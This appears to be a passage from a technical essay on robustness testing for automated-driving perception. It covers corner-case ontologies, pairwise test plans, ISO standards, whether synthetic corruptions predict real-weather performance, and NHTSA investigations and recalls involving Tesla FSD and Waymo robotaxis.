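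The paper presents ten scenarios. At the object level, a vending machine falls onto the road. At the scene level, traffic signs fall in one scenario, and a crowd of runners is in front of the car in another. Scenario-level cases include a car that cuts in closely and a pedestrian who suddenly runs into the road. Software merged existing descriptions to create two further scenarios, including one with the runners ahead and a cyclist swerving in the opposite lane.

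The pixel level suits corruption suites well but fits the ontology poorly. The dead-pixel case has no ontology items of its own, and someone has to run a separate script by hand to damage the images. The designers could also use only objects already in CARLA, a serious restriction for a test of unknown objects.

The evaluation shows that the ten scenarios run, but it doesn't show that they are hard for a perception network. A developer must add a condition for passing to turn the foggy drive into a test, such as keeping enough distance to stop within the visible stretch of road. The vending machine counts as an "unknown object" only if it is missing from the training data of the network being tested.

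In *A Semi-Automated Corner Case Detection and Evaluation Pipeline*, Tülleners, Moers and colleagues (2023) also start from expert descriptions, but they look for matching cases in existing recordings. Experts enter a case in a spreadsheet with its cause, sensor and level, then describe it in an ontology. A traffic jam, for instance, is defined as at least ten vehicles travelling in the same direction as the test car, which is itself moving slowly. Software translates this description into a search of the nuScenes recordings and runs a detector on the results. Any objects the detector misses are confirmed as corner cases for that detector.

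This procedure combines two rival definitions of a hard case, since experts propose the examples and the network's errors determine which ones count. However, it can find only what the dataset's labels describe. Tülleners and colleagues search for overexposure by looking for oncoming traffic at night, but some of those cars will have dim, well-adjusted headlights that don't overexpose the image. They also leave out the scenario level, because their ontology describes single moments.

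### How many combinations are enough?

The number of combinations of road conditions grows quickly as factors are added. Four of the factors that Mallak and Maalouf varied were scene (rural or urban), season (all four), weather (three kinds) and time of day (two options). These four alone give 2 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 48 combinations.

Pairwise testing reduces this number by covering every pair of values, such as snow with night or autumn with urban, rather than every full combination. Season and weather form 4 × 3 = 12 pairs, and each drive can cover only one of them, so the test needs at least 12 drives. The following 12 drives cover every pair.

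| | Dry | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Spring** | Rural, day | Urban, night | Rural, night |
| **Summer** | Urban, night | Rural, day | Urban, day |
| **Autumn** | Rural, night | Urban, day | Rural, day |
| **Winter** | Urban, day | Rural, night | Urban, night |

Snow in summer is unrealistic in most places. A developer can drop it, and the other 11 drives still cover all the remaining pairs.

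The plan can miss failures that need three conditions at once. For example, its only drives in winter snow are in the city. If a network fails to detect the edge of the road when snow covers the verge, the trees are bare and there are no kerbs or buildings, none of the 12 drives will reveal it. The four factors allow 76 combinations of three conditions, and the table covers 48 of them. Covering all 76 would take at least 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 drives.

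Pairwise testing comes from ordinary software, where most faults depend on one or two settings. A perception network's failures may depend on more, because many small losses of contrast can add up until it misses a pedestrian. The network also fails only some of the time under the same conditions, so one drive per combination is weak evidence. If a car completes 300 independent drives without a failure, a developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. Meeting that standard for every combination takes 3,600 drives for the 12 in the pairwise plan and 14,400 for all 48.

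The values are also coarse. "Rain" may mean drizzle in one test and a cloudburst in another, but adding severity levels multiplies the number of combinations again. The suite by Dong and colleagues has 351 pairs of different corruptions, or 8,775 counting five severity levels for each corruption.

No such table covers cases that depend on timing. Bogdoll and colleagues note this limit for descriptions of the operational design domain (ODD) that list conditions and their possible values. Combining the listed values can produce unusual conditions, but it can't capture a danger that develops over time. For example, a dry urban street on a summer day is the same ordinary combination whether or not a pedestrian is about to step out from behind a trailer.

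### What standards and regulations require

ISO 21448, the 2022 standard for hazards that arise without a malfunction, requires developers to look for triggering conditions, which are the parts of a scenario that set off a hazardous reaction. It divides scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous, and aims to make both the known and the unknown hazardous areas acceptably small. Corruption suites help with known hazards, but to find unknown ones, developers need methods such as long test drives or a random search in simulation.

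ISO 34503, published in 2023, provides a common way to describe an operational design domain (ODD). Its three main headings are scenery (such as road types and tunnels), environmental conditions (such as rainfall and lighting) and dynamic elements (such as other traffic). Testers can use these attributes as the factors in a table of combinations.

The ODD also determines what a test result means. If a car is supposed to drive only where visibility exceeds 100 metres, it should detect pedestrians in the two lighter fogs used by Liu and colleagues. In the third, where visibility is 50 metres, it should recognise that it has left its ODD and stop safely or hand over to the driver. An average over all three fogs mixes these two requirements.

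ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers the safety of AI in road vehicles, including training data and monitoring a model in use. It is a "publicly available specification", a preliminary document that ISO can issue faster than a full standard. None of the three ISO documents sets a pass mark, such as a minimum resilience rate.

The UN rules of June 2026 apply to the whole driving system, not just the perception network. The manufacturer must describe the ODD and present a safety case, which Hodge and colleagues define as a structured chain of arguments with documented evidence. They start from the safety requirements for the whole system and derive requirements for each component, such as a pedestrian detector. Testers independent of the developers then check the component on data that wasn't used to train it. Monitoring continues after release because a violated assumption can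 invalidate the safety case.

The tunnel exit shows how a classified shift could become a test. The ODD description lists tunnels and low sun. An analysis under ISO 21448 identifies the sudden brightness as a triggering condition, because a blinded camera could miss a pedestrian. The developer then sets a requirement, for example that the car must detect a pedestrian early enough to stop in at least 99.9% of tests. A test suite supplies recordings altered to look overexposed at graded strengths, a simulator supplies pedestrians who step out at the exit, and unaltered recordings from real tunnels show whether the altered and simulated images are realistic. The results become evidence in the safety case, but results from the suite alone would leave a gap, because a score on altered recordings can't show that the car stops.

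Regulators can also prescribe the scenarios. According to *One Ontology to Rule Them All*, German law requires manufacturers to use a catalogue of test scenarios to demonstrate the safety of Level 4 vehicles, which need no driver within their ODD. A shared catalogue lets regulators compare manufacturers, but manufacturers can train their systems on its scenarios, just as the lidar detectors were trained on their six corruptions. To find out how a car handles situations its developers did not prepare for, an authority would need to keep some scenarios secret or vary their details for each test.

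## Do the levels and the tests match failures on public roads?

Most robustness tests use artificial fog, snow or glare, or simulated streets. They are useful only if networks that do well in them also do well on real roads, and a few researchers have checked whether they do. Crash investigations and recalls are another check, because they show which kinds of shift have caused problems in traffic.

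### Does artificial weather predict real weather?

In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025), Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues took segmentation networks trained on Cityscapes and tested them on two sets of images. The first was ACDC, which contains photographs taken in real fog, rain and snow and at night. The second contained Cityscapes images altered with the 15 corruptions from ImageNet-C, at the third of five strengths. They then measured the correlation between the networks' scores on the two sets.

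| Artificial corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All of ACDC | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Squaring the correlation between two scores gives the share of the variation in one that the other accounts for. Networks' average scores across all corruptions account for about 58% of the variation in their ACDC scores, but their scores in artificial fog account for only 12% of the variation in their scores in real fog.

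The two weak results have plausible explanations. The fog in ImageNet-C is a cloudy pattern that does not vary with distance, and the brightness corruption makes images brighter, so it is an odd substitute for night. More surprisingly, frost, which overlays a picture of ice crystals, predicts performance in real fog better than artificial fog does. Agnihotri and colleagues suggest that frost and real fog may look moderately similar to a network. Alternatively, some networks may handle almost any disturbance better than others. Part of the overall correlation would then reflect the networks' general quality and have little to do with how realistic the corruptions are.

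Even for snow, a strong correlation between artificial and real results doesn't justify Agnihotri and colleagues' conclusion that researchers don't need to photograph real bad weather. Suppose three networks score 70%, 60% and 50% on artificial snow and 50%, 40% and 30% on real snow. The correlation is 1, even though the artificial test overestimates every network's score on real snow by 20 percentage points. A developer can use such a test to choose between networks, but not to decide whether the chosen one is good enough for a real snowstorm. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) also finds a strong correlation, but it compares the same two sets of images, so it adds little independent support.

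### Does a network use the same evidence in a simulated street?

A network could give the same answer on a real street and a simulated one for different reasons. In *C-DFF*, Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) developed a four-step method to detect this. They used 2,126 pairs of images, each pairing a real frame from KITTI with its counterpart from Virtual KITTI 2, a simulated copy of the same drives.

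1. For each image, software searches for a small, smooth change that would move the network's output to a chosen target.
2. The pixels that change most are the "decisive" ones, because the output depends on them.
3. A segmentation network labels the image with the 19 Cityscapes classes, and the software averages the change within each class.
4. The software compares the 19 averages for the real image with those for the simulated one. The score is the mean squared difference.

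They applied this to three networks. In the simulated images, a steering network depended more on terrain, walls and sky, and less on traffic signs, trucks and buildings. A network that marks the drivable area depended more on cars, poles and walls, and one that finds lane lines depended more on walls and sky. If a network steers partly by the simulator's sky, it may pass a simulated test for a reason that does not apply on the road. Unlike a single score, the list of classes also gives developers a place to start improving the simulator.

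The steering result shows the largest shifts but is the least certain of the three. In a check on 50 simulated images, the search for the steering network typically ended 0.40 from its target, well outside the tolerance of 0.08. The method also depends on the segmentation network's labels and on how well the paired images match. Its thresholds for passing come from other pairs of real and simulated images, so a pass means only that a pair differs no more than usual. Safaei and colleagues compared ordinary driving, and nobody has yet used the method to test whether a network that misses a pedestrian in simulated fog would miss one in real fog for the same reason.

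### Tesla's crashes in glare, fog and dust

Full Self-Driving (FSD) is Tesla's camera-only driver-assistance system. It steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must supervise it and be ready to take over. In October 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for vehicle safety, opened an investigation into four crashes that happened after a Tesla using FSD entered an area of poor visibility. In one crash, the car killed a pedestrian. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists sun glare, fog and airborne dust as examples of what reduced visibility.

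The investigation mainly concerns Tesla's "degradation detection system", which is supposed to recognise when the cameras can't see properly and warn the driver. Tesla introduced it when it began to give up radar in mid-2021. On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million vehicles. By then it had identified nine crashes, still with one death. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the summary of the first stage, finds that in the crashes reviewed, the system either failed to detect common conditions that impaired its view or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers also revealed further crashes in similar surroundings. In each, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

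The monitor has to warn the driver when fog begins, because a warning given once an obstacle is visible is of little use. Suppose a car travels at 90 km/h, or 25 metres per second, with a visibility of 50 metres, and a stationary car blocks the lane. Braking at 8 m/s² takes 39 metres, which leaves the driver 11 metres, or less than half a second, to react after the stationary car appears.

Tesla began work on an improved monitor on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash. By Tesla's analysis, the new version might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. NHTSA is concerned that the monitor fails "both as originally deployed and later updated", and is reviewing six more incidents that may be related. In March, the agency didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. Tesla told the agency that limits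 in its data and labelling kept it from identifying such crashes consistently, so there may have been more than nine.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter of 2 July, contains 24 requests, with answers due by 12 August. Several of them are questions that a researcher would ask about any detector of distribution shift:

- how many examples of fog, glare and dust were in the monitor's training and test data, and how many correct and false alarms it gave
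- how much time passes between the moment an obstruction comes into view, the moment the system recognises it and the moment the driver gets an alert
- how far away the system can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare
- whether changes meant to reduce false braking made the system miss more real hazards

Other NHTSA questions concern what drivers were told. The agency asks why a 2024 update changed the alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, and whether public statements such as Elon Musk's "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions" match what the system can do.

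In October 2026, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* described the analysis as still under way. According to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*, NHTSA typically finishes this stage within 18 months, which would be by September 2027, and then either closes the case or pushes for a recall.

### Are cameras enough?

Tesla's main argument for its approach is its safety record. Teslarati's *Tesla plans big safety improvements for Full Self-Driving v15* (2026) reports Tesla's figures for the distance driven between major collisions (those in which an airbag deploys).

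| Who is driving | Miles per major collision |
|---|---|
| Tesla with FSD engaged | 5.1 to 5.7 million |
| Tesla driven manually, with active safety features | 2.1 million |
| US average, as estimated by Tesla | 0.7 million |

The comparison with other Teslas is fairer because the cars are alike, and it still favours FSD by a factor of about 2.5. But the first row measures FSD together with a supervising driver, who may prevent crashes that the cameras alone would not. Drivers may also switch FSD off in fog, which would exclude the hardest miles from its figures. Because the same cars appear in both of the first two rows, the figures can't show whether radar would have helped.

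In April 2025 Tesla also announced a "direct photon-counting" capability that, it said, eliminates the problem of glare. If this means that the network works from raw sensor readings, it could recover detail that the camera's image processing discards, but not detail lost because a photosite was already full. NHTSA has asked for the test results.

There are good reasons to be cautious about adding sensors. A car that brakes for a ghost target on its radar endangers the traffic behind it, and software can come to depend on the extra sensor, as BEVFusion did on its lidar. Musk's objection was narrower. According to 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Electrek's coverage, he conceded in private messages that high-resolution radar combined with vision would beat vision alone, but said no good enough radar existed. The report also says such radars are now common,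 which weakens his objection.

The argument for radar is based on its tolerance of sunlight and fog and on the pattern of the crashes. Radar is best suited to preventing failures such as losing track of a vehicle ahead in glare or fog. Lidar would help in glare but less in fog or dust.

A second sensor would also make it easier for the monitor to detect when the cameras are missing something. A camera-only monitor has to estimate how much is missing from the poor image alone, and a uniformly grey image may contain few clues. If radar detects a car 40 metres ahead and the cameras show an empty road, the monitor can treat the mismatch as a warning sign. I think this is the better argument for radar in these nine crashes, because the driver was supposed to be the backup and often got no useful alert.

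Electrek reports that Tesla removed radar against the advice of its own engineers. One document Tesla gave NHTSA is titled "Radar Saves Us", and the agency has asked for everything related to it, including test records. The title alone doesn't establish what the tests found. The most informative evidence would be a comparison of the same cars in the same fog with and without radar. NHTSA may receive something close to that, because it has requested Tesla's validation work from before and after radar was removed in 2021.

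### Waymo's flooded road, closed lanes and hidden officer

Waymo's robotaxis carry lidar and radar as well as cameras, and have no driver to take over. Most of their failures in 2026 were of a different kind.

On 20 April an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a speed limit of 40 mph. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected potentially untraversable water and drove on at reduced speed. The Washington Times (2026) reports that the flood, in San Antonio, swept the car away and that nobody was hurt. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. Its interim remedy narrowed the operational design domain, using weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads that might flood, but did not change the driving software.

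In six events in Phoenix on 11 and 19 April, Waymo cars failed to recognise ramp-closure signs and drove into planned freeway construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes under construction. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) says the system gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. In June, Waymo updated 3,871 vehicles to recognise such zones better, give them more priority and slow down when uncertain.

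AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* counts eleven more closed-lane incidents after the update, between 1 October and 9 November, none with a collision or injury. TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi* describes another event, in which a Waymo tried to pass police cars that were deliberately slowing the traffic behind them, and briefly used the shoulder. California's Department of Motor Vehicles called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" and barred them from the state's freeways, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*. Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide and filed another recall, but was still working on a remedy in late November. Without the number of freeway miles driven before and after June, an outsider can't tell whether the update reduced the rate of such incidents.

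A second recall, filed on the same day, concerns police hand signals. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) puts the recalled fleet at 4,488 vehicles. On 8 May, a Waymo stopped at a junction when an officer directing traffic signalled it to. Crossing traffic then hid the officer. The junction looked clear, so the car moved off and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

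The same article reports that NHTSA is examining nearly 3,000 Waymos because cars kept passing stopped school buses with flashing red lights. Most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed a fix. As with the closed lanes, fixing a known failure did not reliably fix similar ones.

### Emergency scenes and the crash rate

On 8 July 2026 NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to automated vehicle developers about a "clear pattern" of interference with police, ambulances and firefighters. NHTSA had documented driverless cars driving into active emergency scenes or blocking emergency crews. Others failed to recognise flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire or traffic cones. Morrison named no company, but Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) describes Waymo as the obvious target.

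Morrison demanded solutions by the end of July. The Next Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* quotes him as calling the problem a "functional insufficiency", a term from ISO 21448 for a limit in performance. He added that emergency scenes "are not rare or extreme 'edge cases.'" That is true if an edge case is something rare on the road. Koopman's more recent definition depends on the training data, so a common event can still be an edge case. Morrison's point holds under both definitions, because a developer who knows that an event is common has less excuse for leaving it out of the training data.

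Waymo reports 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, a figure that TecnoAndroid repeats. This is compatible with the evidence above. The eleven closed-lane incidents of the autumn don't count toward a crash rate because nobody was hit, and neither does a two-minute delay to an ambulance behind a stationary robotaxi. A low crash rate is good evidence about everyday situations, but much weaker evidence about encounters with construction workers on a closed freeway, who make up a tiny share of the people a robotaxi passes. Equally, a list of incidents without the miles driven can't show that a robotaxi is more dangerous than a human driver.

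### Assigning the incidents to levels and sources

The table classifies these events by the five levels and the four source layers. The last column adds the part of the system that responded badly, which neither scheme records.

| Incident | Level | Source layer | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla, sun glare | Pixel (global outlier) | Sensor, physical | Monitor warned late or not at all; in some crashes, FSD missed the vehicle ahead |
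| Tesla, fog | Domain | Content | As for glare |
| Tesla, airborne dust | Pixel, domain or object | Sensor or content | As for glare |
| Waymo, flooded road | Scene | Content | Car detected the water and drove on |
| Waymo, Phoenix ramp closures | Scene | Content, perhaps method | Car did not recognise the closure |
| Waymo, Bay Area cones | Scene | Content, perhaps method | Recognition, priorities or both |
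| Waymo, police slowing traffic | Scenario | Temporal | Not clear from public accounts |
| Waymo, hidden officer | Scenario | Temporal | Car did not keep to an earlier instruction |

The Tesla investigation groups together conditions from different levels. NHTSA's letter defines reduced visibility as conditions that the vehicle can't clear, such as glare, fog and dust that remain. The agency separates these from ordinary rain, darkness and some bright light, which wipers, headlights and a change of exposure can deal with. For a monitor that determines whether to alert the driver, this division is more practical than the one between pixel and domain. An engineer who wants to repair the system still needs the levels, because a better camera might fix glare but will do little about fog.

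Glare is the shift, but the monitor's failure to warn the driver has a separate cause, most likely in the method layer, and needs a second label. The problem is at the input level if the monitor's training data contained few examples of glare, and at the model level if the data contained plenty and the monitor still missed it. The figures NHTSA has requested would help distinguish the two. Neither scheme has a level for the yellow alert without a chime. A monitor can recognise the fog correctly and still fail if the driver doesn't notice the warning.

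The flooded road is a scene-level case because the car evidently recognised flood water and detected it where the road should have been. It would be an object-level case for the Cityscapes network, which has no class for water. The error was the decision to continue, which neither label identifies, so training on more images of floods would probably not have helped much. The Bay Area incidents are even harder to classify because Waymo's explanation leaves open whether the cars failed to recognise the construction zone or recognised it and prioritised something else.

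The case of the hidden officer fits the scheme best. It closely resembles the three images by Bogdoll and colleagues in which a pedestrian is missing from the middle image. The frame in which the car moved off may have looked ordinary, and only the earlier frames showed that the car should stay put.

A standard corruption suite covers only the first two of these eight rows, and even for those it measures whether a detector still finds the cars, not whether a monitor warns the driver in time. Testing the Waymo cases would require staged or simulated road closures, floods and police officers, with pass criteria based on what the car does.

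The eight rows are also a poor sample of failures on the road, because they include only events that someone reported and a regulator pursued. The public often learns too little to classify the rest. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, point to redactions in the federal crash records. On 13 October 2026 a Tesla drove through a closed freeway in Fairfield, California, past cones, flares and emergency lights, and seriously injured two officers in a parked patrol car. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD engaged. It looks like another scene-level case, but investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active when Digital Trends reported the crash. Until they read the car's logs, nobody can say whether the cameras, the network, the planner or only the driver failed.
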